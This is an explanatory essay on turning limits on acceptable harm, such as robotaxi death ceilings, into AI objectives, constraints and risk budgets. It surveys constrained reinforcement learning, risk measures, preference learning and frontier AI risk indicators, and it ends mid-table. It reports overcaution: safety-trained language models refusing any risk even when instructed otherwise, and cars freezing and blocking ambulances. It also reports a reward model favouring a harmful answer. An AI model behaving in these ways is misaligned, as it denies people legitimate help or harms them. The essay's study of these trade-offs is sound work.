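The penalty w is a price per death, such as the US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. It applies in every situation, so the car can brake hard where braking has little downside and brake less where braking is itself dangerous.

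*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) works through two such situations using a test from American negligence law, under which someone may be liable for a harm if the burden of preventing it was less than its probability times the loss. In the first situation, a child chases a ball into a quiet residential street. The burden of stopping abruptly is 28,000 in the example's units, mainly lost time and comfort, against an expected loss of about 1.16 million, so the car should stop. In the second, the same thing happens on a busy highway, where the car behind might crash into one that stops abruptly. The burden of stopping is now about 1.88 million and the expected loss about 870,000, so the test doesn't require the stop. The figures are illustrative, but they show how one formula can produce different behaviour in different places.

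Designers can easily penalise or reward the wrong things. Kraus and colleagues point out that a car that only minimises penalties may never leave its parking place, because standing still incurs none. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 research papers on training cars to drive used objectives that rewarded or penalised particular ways of driving as well as the results. One objective penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Designers can also count a harm twice, for instance by penalising both collisions and repair bills.

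Leaving risk out of the objective is worse. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), cars that learned from rewards for progress alone had high accident rates. Adding penalties for risk reduced collisions and helped the cars get further along their routes, presumably because fewer trips ended early in a crash.

### A limit on expected harm

A limit restricts which policies the algorithm may choose, rather than including harm in the score. The standard version is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each next situation after an action, and a reward for every step. For a car, a situation includes the positions and speeds of everything nearby, the actions are steering, braking and accelerating, and the reward might be progress towards the destination. "Markov"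 means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action.

The constrained version adds a cost for each step, such as the deaths it causes, and a limit d on the total. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[total reward under π], subject to E[total cost under π] ≤ d

With deaths as the cost and d set to 4, the quickest permitted design is B. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this kind of limit among the most popular of the seven it reviews. It also notes that researchers are applying similar methods to language models, to keep answers harmless without making them unhelpful. There, the cost is a score for how harmful an answer looks, which is much harder to connect to injuries than a count of crashes is.

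This kind of limit covers only the average, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it doesn't guarantee that any single run stays below d. Many algorithms also *discount* the future, multiplying rewards and costs by a factor slightly below 1 for each step ahead, because this helps them learn. If the factor is 0.99 per second, a crash five minutes into a trip counts only about 5% as much as one at the start. Unless engineers leave harm undiscounted, a car could meet its limit even if its driving became dangerous late in the trip.

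### How prices and limits correspond

At $20 an hour for riders' time, moving from Design A to B costs about $89 million per death avoided, and moving from B to C costs about $533 million. Design A is therefore the best choice if the price put on avoiding a death is below about $89 million, B if it is between the two figures, and C if it is above about $533 million. Each of these price ranges leads to the same design as a range of ceilings.

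| Price per death | Ceiling on expected deaths a year | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Below $89 million | 6 or more | A |
| $89 million to $533 million | From 3 to just under 6 | B |
| Above $533 million | From 1 to just under 3 | C |

A ceiling of 4 has the same effect as any price in B's range, so its shadow price is between $89 million and $533 million. A regulator who sets that ceiling must be willing to spend at least $89 million per death avoided, more than six times the American value of a statistical life. The association's ceiling of 2 implies at least $533 million. Parties who argue in different terms can use this conversion to bargain on a common scale. They may also find that their own views conflict, as when an official supports both a ceiling of 4 and a price of $14.2 million.

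The match holds only while circumstances stay the same. If the fleet's driving doubled, Design B would kill 6 people a year. A ceiling of 4 would then force the operator to use C, which would kill 2. A price of $100 million would still select B, because the extra travel time and the deaths would both have doubled. A ceiling therefore suits someone who cares about total deaths, and a price suits someone who cares about the cost of each life saved.

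Learning algorithms can use the correspondence to find a price automatically. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they turn the limit into a penalty:

score = reward − λ × (cost − d)

The multiplier λ acts as the price. It tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and fall when the policy stays below it. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an update rule that, for a ceiling on deaths, amounts to

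new λ = old λ + step × (deaths − limit), but never less than zero

Suppose engineers apply this rule to a simulation of the fleet, with a limit of 4 and a step of $50 million per death. The price starts at zero, so the algorithm picks Design A, which kills 6 people, and the price rises to $100 million. The algorithm then picks B, which kills 3, and the price falls to $50 million, so the algorithm picks A again. From then on it repeats a cycle of A once and B twice. Each cycle averages 4 deaths, so the limit holds in the long run, but the algorithm never settles on one design.

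The best policy here is a mixture of A and B, but no fixed price reliably selects it. A fleet that used A for a third of its trips and B for the rest would also average 4 deaths, and it would save riders more time than B alone. At exactly $89 million, A, B and every mixture of them score the same. At any other price, either A or B alone scores higher than the mixture.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible somewhere else. No fixed rewards for visiting these places ensure that the agent learns to do this. They instead keep adjusting the rewards while the agent works, and prove that under certain assumptions it then meets its requirements on average over time. That is enough for a patrol robot, but robotaxis that worked this way would be more dangerous in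 some weeks than in others, and the safer weeks would not help a pedestrian who was hit in a dangerous one.

### Limits on bad years

"At most 4 deaths a year" could describe the average or the count in each year. If fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate and kill one person each, the yearly counts follow a *Poisson distribution*, which gives these results:

| Design | Average deaths a year | Chance of more than 4 in a year | Average in the worst 5% of years |
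|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 71% | 11.5 |
| B | 3 | 18% | 7.0 |
| C | 1 | 0.4% | 3.5 |

Design B meets the limit on average but exceeds 4 deaths in about 18% of years. Engineers could instead limit the probability of a bad year, a form that *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for costs in general:

P(more than 4 deaths in a year) ≤ 5%

This rules out B and requires C. The length of the period matters too. If the limit is 40 deaths in ten years, again with 95% probability, B passes, because good years offset bad ones and the chance of exceeding 40 is only about 3%. Wachi and colleagues also review limits that must hold with certainty. No running design could meet such a limit, since even C might have a terrible year. An engineer can't tell from the words alone which reading to use, so somebody has to choose.

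The regulator's limit of 4 deaths a year may be almost equivalent to the association's limit of 2, which applies to the average. If the regulator means that the fleet must have at most 4 deaths in 95% of years, the fleet can average no more than about 1.97 deaths a year.

Algorithms handle averages more easily than probabilities, so engineers often replace a limit on a probability with a stricter limit on an average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a suitable limit on expected cost can keep a probability within bounds, but that the two limits are not equivalent. For example, an average of 0.25 deaths a year guarantees at most a 5% chance of 5 or more deaths, however the deaths are distributed. If they follow a Poisson distribution, an average of 1.97 meets the same 5% limit, so a limit of 0.25 would needlessly reject Design C.

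A limit on the probability of a bad year also does not account for how bad that year is. The fleet in the earlier example, which usually kills nobody but has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a shared fault that kills 400, would pass the 95% test. Design B would fail it, although B has almost no chance of killing even 20 people in a year.

*Conditional value at risk* takes account of the size of the disaster. Its definition, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) gives it, has two steps. The first finds the *value at risk*, the level that outcomes exceed only in a chosen worst share of cases. The second takes the average over that worst share. A target might then be

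average deaths in the worst 5% of years ≤ 8

Design B passes with an average of 7. The fleet with the shared fault fails with an average of 80, because its worst 5% of years are the 1% of years with 400 deaths and another 4% with none. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes uses of this measure in investment, medical treatment and robotics.

The weakness of averaging over the worst years is that the result depends on the events people know least about. If the chance of the shared fault were 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 100, the average would fall from 80 to 8 and the fleet would pass. A few years of driving couldn't show which chance was right. The result also depends on the share of years included. With a 1 in 100 chance, the average over the worst 1% of years would be 400.

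### Strict priorities

A *lexicographic* rule puts goals in a fixed order, as a dictionary does with letters:

first minimise deaths; then, among the designs that tie, minimise travel time

This rule selects C from the three running designs. No saving in time can outweigh any increase in deaths, which may be what someone with a zero target wants. But designs rarely tie exactly, so the second goal almost never affects the result. A design that killed 0.99 people a year and took three hours per trip would beat C. Engineers can loosen the rule by treating designs as tied if they are within, say, 2 deaths of the best. The rule then selects B, but choosing 2 is itself a trade-off between deaths and time.

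Priorities are more useful for ranking limits. In one experiment in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), drones had to fly through a tunnel without hitting the wall or coming too close to each other, while also respecting a softer limit. A method that put avoiding the wall first got the drones through by letting them briefly break the other limits. With methods that gave each limit its own learned penalty weight but did not rank them, the drones hit the wall.

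In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) point out that a fixed order has a drawback, because the right trade-off can depend on context. A car that always ranks road markings above making way for others would block an ambulance even if the opposite lane were empty.

### A penalty on counterfactual harm

Every formula so far counts deaths regardless of whether the same people would have died anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that this distinction matters morally. It imagines a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80% and kills the rest. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment kills nobody, while 10% of all patients would have recovered untreated but are killed by the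 second. Doctors prefer the first, yet an objective based only on survival rates would treat the two as equal.

Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm = E[max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)]

The system then maximises

score = well-being − λ × harm

In this formula, λ measures how strongly the system avoids causing harm. The gain over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so if λ is 10, the system accepts one unit of harm only for at least 11 units of benefit.

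Richens and colleagues tested this in a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on data from randomised trials. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when λ was zero and 17.3 mg when λ was 100. In the model, a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%, because near the dose with the greatest average effect, small improvements came with large increases in harm. The study did not test the lower doses on patients, so its results are evidence more about the objective than about the drug.

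Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of about $100, with a wide spread. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it penalises all variation in the return, including variation it did not cause. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return.

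Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actual outcomes will lead to needless harm after some change in circumstances. They don't show that such a change is likely. Their alternative requires a model of what causes each outcome, and someone has to choose the default.

Both requirements are difficult for the robotaxi fleet. Suppose human driving is the default. Design A kills 3 pedestrians where human drivers would kill 2, so on average at least one person dies who would otherwise have lived. If A's victims are all different people from those human drivers would have killed, that number is 6. The death totals are the same in both cases, so engineers can't calculate the harm from them.

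A large λ can also rule out a service that saves lives. Suppose Design C saves all 10 people whom human drivers would have killed but kills one other person. Any λ above 9 then gives human driving the higher score, even though it kills 9 more people. If the default were that nobody travelled, every death the fleet caused would count as harm.

### Limits that no design can meet

Suppose the city persuades the other parties to write a limit of zero deaths into the software and to require the fleet to run. No design can meet both requirements, and the result depends on the kind of software.

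When no path satisfies every rule, planning software that recalculates the car's path from moment to moment will use a fallback, usually stopping. Wu and Lyu give the example of a car that must make way for an ambulance, never cross a double yellow line and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. In a narrow or partly blocked lane, there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies all three rules, in which case the car freezes and obstructs the road. They connect this problem with reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin.

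A learning algorithm may instead keep raising the price of a death. With a limit of zero and the same $50 million step as before, the price in the fleet example rises from zero to $300 million, then $450 million, then $600 million, and the algorithm then switches to Design C. Design C still causes one death a year, so the price keeps rising by $50 million every round, without end. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when the algorithm sets a separate multiplier for each starting situation, the multiplier tends to infinity wherever no policy can meet the limit, so the reward stops mattering there.

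In practice, the rising penalty for an unmet limit can ruin learning. In one experiment in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the multiplier on an unmet limit grew until performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept learning stable. In another test, the agent met all its limits but completely failed at its main task. It learned to do both after the researchers added success as a further requirement. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this requirement as reaching the goal in 99% of attempts.

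Engineers can prepare for impossible limits by adding *slack*, an amount u by which the system may exceed the limit at a charge:

expected deaths ≤ 0 + u, with a charge that rises with u

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes a general version of this method. Its algorithm relaxes the limit until relaxing it slightly more would add as much to the charge as it would gain elsewhere. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the same balance. For the fleet, a charge of $100 million per death selects Design B, exactly as a price of $100 million would. The city ought to know before it agrees that the charge turns its prohibition into a price.

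Wu and Lyu also use slack. They divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones, then relax the negotiable rules by the smallest possible total. This avoids freezing, but the total adds together different kinds of violation. Suppose a car can get past an obstacle either by crossing the line by half a metre or by passing a cyclist 40 centimetres closer than the rule allows. Minimising the total would mean passing closer to the cyclist, although crossing the line would be much safer if the other lane were empty. A later step reduces this problem by allowing somewhat more relaxation and comparing the likely consequences. For each person or vehicle nearby, it multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity and by how vulnerable they are.

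### Dividing a fleet's limit among manoeuvres

Engineers can't apply a yearly ceiling on deaths directly to a single decision, such as whether a car should overtake a cyclist, so they treat the ceiling as a *risk budget* and give each trip or manoeuvre a share. A ceiling of 4 deaths over 200 million trips allows 1 death per 50 million trips. If trips average 20 risky encounters and each encounter gets an equal share, the limit is 1 death per billion encounters.

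Under *Boole's inequality*, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events aren't independent. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to replace one overall risk limit with separate limits that add up to no more than the original. The sum somewhat overstates the risk if two failures can happen together. For example, two independent 1% risks give a combined risk of 1.99%, not 2%. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calculates that the overstatement becomes very small for overall limits below 1%.

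Equal shares are simple, but *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes them as generally too conservative. Dividing the same total differently can change how the system behaves. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares three divisions of one budget in a simple control problem. The controller was boldest when later steps had larger shares, and it broke the true limit with an average probability of 1.7%. When earlier steps had larger shares, it was more cautious and that probability was 0.25%.

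The unit of the budget also matters. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives a formula for a risk budget that is fixed per task, grows with time, or combines both. If the budget were fixed per trip, a car would have to drive more carefully per mile on a long trip than on a short one.

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, show how a broad limit can become a limit on a single encounter. They begin with how rarely a car may hit a pedestrian at a given speed. Impacts below 10 km/h may happen once in 100,000 hours of driving, but impacts above 40 km/h only once in a billion hours. They then take account of how often pedestrians appear in the road:

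allowed chance of impact per encounter = hours between encounters ÷ required hours between impacts

For a car travelling at 50 km/h, they assume one encounter every 1,000 hours on urban roads and one every million hours on highways. The allowed chance of an impact above 40 km/h is therefore 1 in a million per encounter on an urban road and 1 in 1,000 on a highway. Under an earlier method they describe, a car that cannot meet the required figure must drive more slowly on that road.

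This division keeps the overall rate within the limit, but it gives someone who walks onto a highway a thousandth of the protection per encounter that someone crossing a city street gets. An operator can defend the difference because equal protection would slow all highway traffic to guard against a very rare event, though a person stranded beside a broken-down car might reasonably disagree.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that engineers may also need to change the shares during development, once they see how safely the system performs. If night-time pedestrian detection turns out worse than planned, they might still meet the fleet's total by making motorway driving safer, but pedestrians would then bear more of the risk. A limit on pedestrian deaths therefore needs its own budget, which engineers cannot trade against other risks.

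### Acting before the parties agree

Engineers don't always need complete agreement before they build something. Any price between $89 million and $533 million per death selects Design B, so a party that would pay $100 million and one that would pay $500 million can leave their dispute unresolved unless a new design makes the choice depend on it. Even then, they can proceed without settling the dispute if they agree on something else.

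A system could stay uncertain about its objective and ask people, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has long advocated. Suppose the system gives equal odds to a correct price of $50 million and one of $200 million. B is the better choice on average. But if the correct price is $50 million, A would have been better by about $117 million a year, because B costs $267 million in time and avoids deaths worth only $150 million. The chance of that is one half, so learning the correct price before choosing is worth up to about $58 million a year.

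Asking works well when one person knows the answer and has time to give it. But the operator and the city have already answered, and further questions would only confirm that they disagree. If the software treated both answers as equally likely to be correct, it would be using a weighted sum that gives each half the weight. The designers would have to decide whom the system asks, how it combines conflicting answers and what it does while it waits, and a car half a second from a crash can't wait.

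Another possibility is to show people a range of efficient options and let them choose. Wu and Lyu find options that are Pareto optimal across several measures by minimising one measure while capping the others, then repeating the calculation with different caps. For the fleet, minimising travel time with deaths capped at 6, 3 and 1 gives Designs A, B and C. This method would exclude a design with 4 deaths and 26-minute trips because B is both safer and quicker, so the parties would avoid arguing over it.

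They still have to agree on what to measure. If they counted pedestrian deaths separately and the 26-minute design caused fewer of them than B, that design would return to the list. With enough measures, almost no design drops off the list. Somebody must also have the authority to choose from it. A committee can do that before launch, but a car in traffic needs a rule to make the choice.

The most cautious approach is to act only where every party's target permits it. Applying this rule to whole designs would close the service, as would using the strictest ceiling. The rule is more useful for approving changes to a fleet already in operation. A new sensor that reduced both deaths and travel time, without increasing pedestrian deaths, should satisfy every party.

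For anything more controversial, the system needs a fallback, and no fallback is neutral. Even stopping, which seems safe, can block an ambulance, and leaving the roads to human drivers means 10 deaths a year. The parties would therefore have to agree on a fallback, on who has a say, and on whether approval counts if people give it for incompatible reasons.

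## The people and data that carry the decision into the system

A formula for limiting deaths needs numbers, and the cars need examples to learn from. A *translator* is a person who turns a decision about acceptable harm into measures, data, thresholds and objectives, and can explain the result to the people who made the decision. Few organisations have a job with that title. Several people usually share the work, often without noticing that some of their technical choices affect who gets hurt.

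### The translator's tasks

Suppose the regulator rules that the invented fleet may cause at most 4 expected deaths a year, and no more pedestrian deaths than human drivers would. The translator first asks whether a single year with 6 deaths would be a breach, and whether the pedestrian rule covers the whole city or each district. The regulator has to answer these questions, even though an engineer could do so in a minute, because the answers can change which design the operator may use.

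The next task is to define the harm. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo robotaxi, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them and drove off. This death counts if the definition covers every fatal crash in which a robotaxi made contact, but probably not if it covers only deaths the robotaxi could reasonably have prevented. The translator also needs a cut-off for counting victims who die later in hospital, which American road statistics put at 30 days.

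Measures have to match the definition. The regulator's ceiling counts people, but American operators' federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, as Waymo explains on its safety data page. A crash that kills three people looks the same in these reports as one that kills one. Rates can also mislead. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Comparing the first figure with a robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles makes the robotaxi seem twice as dangerous as a human driver, when it is equally safe.

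The translator then builds scenarios for training and testing. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a test set of mostly daytime scenes could make a car look safer for pedestrians than it is. People also have to label which responses are acceptable, and somebody writes their instructions. "Mark uncomfortable braking as bad" and "mark passing within 1.5 metres as bad" would lead to cars that drive differently, even if the labelers watched the same video.

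Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, describe a method for choosing thresholds for language models, based on risk management in finance. A developer finds out how much error the stakeholders tolerate, collects answers that people have labelled as sound or invented, picks the cut-off score that gives the tolerated error rate, and tests it on held-back data. The statistics are careful, but the method assumes that somebody has already turned the stakeholders' attitudes into an error rate, a step the paper leaves outside its scope.

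That missing step is easy to get wrong. Suppose stakeholders will tolerate "5% invented answers", and the developer picks a cut-off that lets through 5% of invented answers and 90% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are invented, users see 10 invented answers and 720 sound ones, so 1.4% of what they see is invented. If 600 are invented, users see 30 invented answers and 360 sound ones, or 7.7%. The stakeholders probably meant that at most 5% of the answers users see could be invented, and the second case exceeds that limit.

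After checking the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on the road, the translator reports to the regulator. The report is more useful if it describes consequences, because a regulator told only that the braking threshold is 1% may approve it without understanding its effects. For example, with invented numbers, the translator might say, "Out of 10,000 people at the kerb, this setting makes the car brake needlessly for 600 and fail to brake for 1 who steps out. A looser setting would cut the needless stops to 100 but fail to brake for 4 who step out." The regulator can accept or reject that trade-off, and if they reject it, the translator returns to an earlier task.

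Existing professions already do much of this work.

| Profession | What it does now | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | Identify hazards, run tests, write safety cases | Authority to decide how much risk strangers should bear |
| Data scientists | Choose measures, labels and thresholds | Contact with the people affected |
| Economists and policy analysts | Price deaths and time, study who gains and loses | Detailed knowledge of the software |
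| Lawyers | Define duties and liability | Training in statistics |
| Survey researchers and facilitators | Find out what people accept | Means of checking what engineers build |
| Auditors | Check the work independently | Full access, and an agreed standard to audit against |

No individual is likely to cover all the columns, but a team could. The team still needs one person who can follow the decision from the regulator's ruling to the software, because small changes in meaning at each handover can add up to a different policy.

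### Choices that a formula cannot settle

Passi and Barocas described such a change of meaning in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), after six months of fieldwork with a corporate data-science team. One project was meant to help a company find better sales leads for car dealers among customers who needed special loans because of poor credit. The team could not measure a lead's "quality" directly, so after a series of practical compromises over data and cost, the question became whether a customer's credit score was above a cut-off. The team negotiated the problem repeatedly but rarely discussed the ethics of the alternatives. The question could shift from which customers a dealer could help to which customers were least poor without anyone intending harm.

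The choice of what an algorithm predicts can greatly change who gets help. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used American health algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their need for care. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm ranked Black patients as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so testing its accuracy on costs would not have exposed the problem.

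Better data could fix the health algorithm, since most people agree that sicker patients need more help. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) addresses cases where people share no such standard. It distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, where a right answer exists but the system hasn't learned it yet, from *normative indeterminacy*, where there is no prior agreement for the system to learn. More surveys and demonstrations reduce normative uncertainty, but the people involved have to resolve indeterminacy by deliberating and deciding.

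Dobbe and colleagues take their idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that they are not exactly equal and neither is better. A small improvement to one option would settle a tie, but it need not settle a choice between options on a par. For instance, someone torn between Designs B and C might still be torn if C's trips became a minute shorter. Chang wrote about individuals, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups, whose members also differ in power and interests.

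An economist could rightly object that the parties reveal a price whatever they choose. Picking B over both A and C, for example, puts a price on each death avoided. But the price results from the decision, so a translator could not have looked it up beforehand. Even someone who rejects Chang's theory, and thinks that one of two options must always be better or the two must be equal, can accept that engineers have no special standing to pick the number.

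Dobbe and colleagues want developers to make explicit commitments about whom a system serves and how people will judge it, and to give stakeholders ways to object. They treat dissent as a sign that the specification may be wrong. If the pedestrians' association complains that cars creep into crossings, for example, the translator should ask whether "no contact" was the right measure, even if the cars have met it perfectly. But organised groups complain more effectively than others, so a developer who follows complaints alone will neglect people with less time to make them.

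### WeBuildAI

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues tried to let stakeholders do part of the translation themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations serving people in need. Someone had to choose whether each donation went to a nearby organisation, which saved volunteers' time, or to a distant one that might need the food more.

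Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. The researchers first established which facts participants thought relevant, such as travel time, local poverty and how recently an organisation had received food. Participants then repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, and software fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the fitted model and choose the one that represented them better, and most chose the fitted model.

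For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants had also said how much influence each group should have, and on average they gave staff the most and donors the least. The system then showed its top recommendations to a dispatcher at the charity, who made the final decision.

When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it directed more food to poorer areas than the dispatchers had, without lengthening journeys much. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the process exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been allocating food. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group at one charity, and the comparison used historical records, so it could not show whether volunteers would have accepted every new route.

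A robotaxi regulator could copy the separate models, the visible weights and the chance for participants to reject a model that misrepresents them. The dispatcher's review is harder to copy, because nobody can review a car's decision half a second before a crash. A charity can also make up for a poor allocation the following week. People understand a choice between two food banks, but a choice between a 1-in-a-million and a 3-in-a-million risk may confuse them, and a model built from their answers would reflect that confusion.

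### Indicators for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI can rarely count the harms they most want to prevent, so they need measurable substitutes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes deriving these from a risk tolerance. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a signal of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a signal of how well the safeguards work, such as how often users trick the model into ignoring its rules. The developer pairs them in an if-then rule, so that if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must meet its own.

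Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a company will accept no more than a 1% chance a year that its model causes about $500 million in economic damage. If the model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the company must protect it at security level 3 on a published scale for guarding AI models against theft.

The framework leaves the reasoning between those numbers to risk models and expert judgement, which might work as follows, using invented figures. Suppose experts think that criminals who stole a model with a 60% score would have a 20% chance of causing such damage within the year. To keep the risk below 1%, the chance of theft must stay below 5%, because 5% × 20% = 1%. If level 3 security holds it to 4%, the risk is 0.8% and the company may proceed. Suppose a later version solves 80% of the challenges and the experts raise the chance of damage after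 a theft to 40%. With the same security, the risk is 1.6%, so the company must cut the chance of theft below 2.5% or pause development.

Any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. This makes it harder for a company to relax its safeguards without admitting that it accepts more risk. But the calculation covers only theft. Paying customers could misuse the same model, so the company would have to divide the 1% among several routes to harm and set an indicator for each.

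The experts' 20% estimate is the weak point. If their estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, the tolerable chance of theft would range from 20% down to 2%, and whoever combined the estimates would largely decide whether the company could continue. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying the link between capabilities and risk remains difficult. They suggest asking experts which specific tasks a model would have to complete before it raised criminals' chances by, say, 10 percentage points, and building a test from those tasks. That would at least connect a score to a real event, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't do.

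They also think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as America's aviation regulator does in allowing fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until then, they want developers to state their own tolerance and consult the public. A company that publishes only its indicators has still chosen a tolerance, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

### Disputes that training data settles unnoticed

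The training data can also settle a question that the parties believe is still open. Suppose engineers show people pairs of clips in which a car approaches a crossing at 20, 15 or 10 mph, ask which clip is better, and train a reward model on the answers. Riders prefer faster approaches and pedestrians prefer slower ones. If riders supply 60% of the labels and pedestrians the rest, the 20 mph clip wins 60% of its comparisons, the 15 mph clip 50% and the 10 mph clip 40%, so the model learns to favour speed. If riders supply 40%, the order reverses. The contractor who recruited the labellers has in effect decided which group's preference the model learns, and the parties may never find out.

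*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) analyses this problem and uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. Hidden context can be the labeller's identity, as with the riders and pedestrians, or the instructions the labeller received. The paper proves the link between standard training and the Borda count, so training on the data may settle a dispute by a voting rule that the parties had considered and rejected.

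They also tested a dataset in which some labellers had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless. A reward model trained on both sometimes scored a harmful answer above a refusal, because it had learned from the helpfulness labels to favour compliance. Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range can indicate that people probably disagreed, but the developer still has to decide how cautious to be in those cases. In the experiment, choosing caution made the model prefer harmful answers less often. Recording which group each labeller belongs to would be simpler where privacy allows it, although nobody can record every difference that matters.

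Training can change a system's attitude to risk even when its developers are trying to change something else. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tests of risk attitude, repeating each test 100 times per model. The models described their own attitude in some tests and divided money between safe and risky investments in others. Their attitudes varied widely. Models that an outside leaderboard ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but in the two tests that Ouyang and colleagues highlight, the risk ranking accounted for only 8% to 9% of the variation in safety ranking.

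To find out whether safety training causes caution, researchers further trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. The change was clearest in Mistral, a small model with few built-in safeguards.

| Test of Mistral | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Average stake from $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
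| Average stake from $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Share put in a stock index fund (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The bet had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. It gained about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral investor would have staked everything. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score for ethical answers reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Instructions did little to reverse the change in Mistral. When told to love risk, the original model staked an average of $8.16 out of $10, while the retrained version staked nothing.

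An earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), tested how well versions of Mistral could forecast companies' investment from transcripts of their calls with analysts. Training on one of the three qualities improved the forecasts, but training on all three made them worse because the model became so cautious that it predicted almost no change for any company.

There is strong evidence that this training changed the models' answers, but it is less clear whether it changed a general attitude to risk. A model that stakes zero whatever its instructions may have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The retrained Mistral's score on a sentiment-recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%, so the training may have damaged it in other ways. Commercial developers use far more data and more stages of training. Ouyang and colleagues describe each model's risk attitude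 as remarkably stable, but *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether models have anything like people's persistent risk preferences.

A translator can act on the finding without settling that question. If a bank's committee has approved an assistant with a moderate attitude to risk, someone should repeat the tests after every round of training, including rounds meant only to make the assistant more polite or honest.

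### How much driving would prove a target

Checking a robotaxi fleet's death rate looks simpler, because anyone can count deaths and miles. But deaths are so rare that a safe fleet and a fairly dangerous one can have the same record for years. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in M miles is

e^(−rM)

Someone who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below r needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires M to be about 3 ÷ r. That is 300 million miles for a rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, and about 750 million miles for the regulator's ceiling of 4 deaths per billion miles. A single death increases the required mileage considerably.

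| Rate to rule out, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300 million | 474 million |
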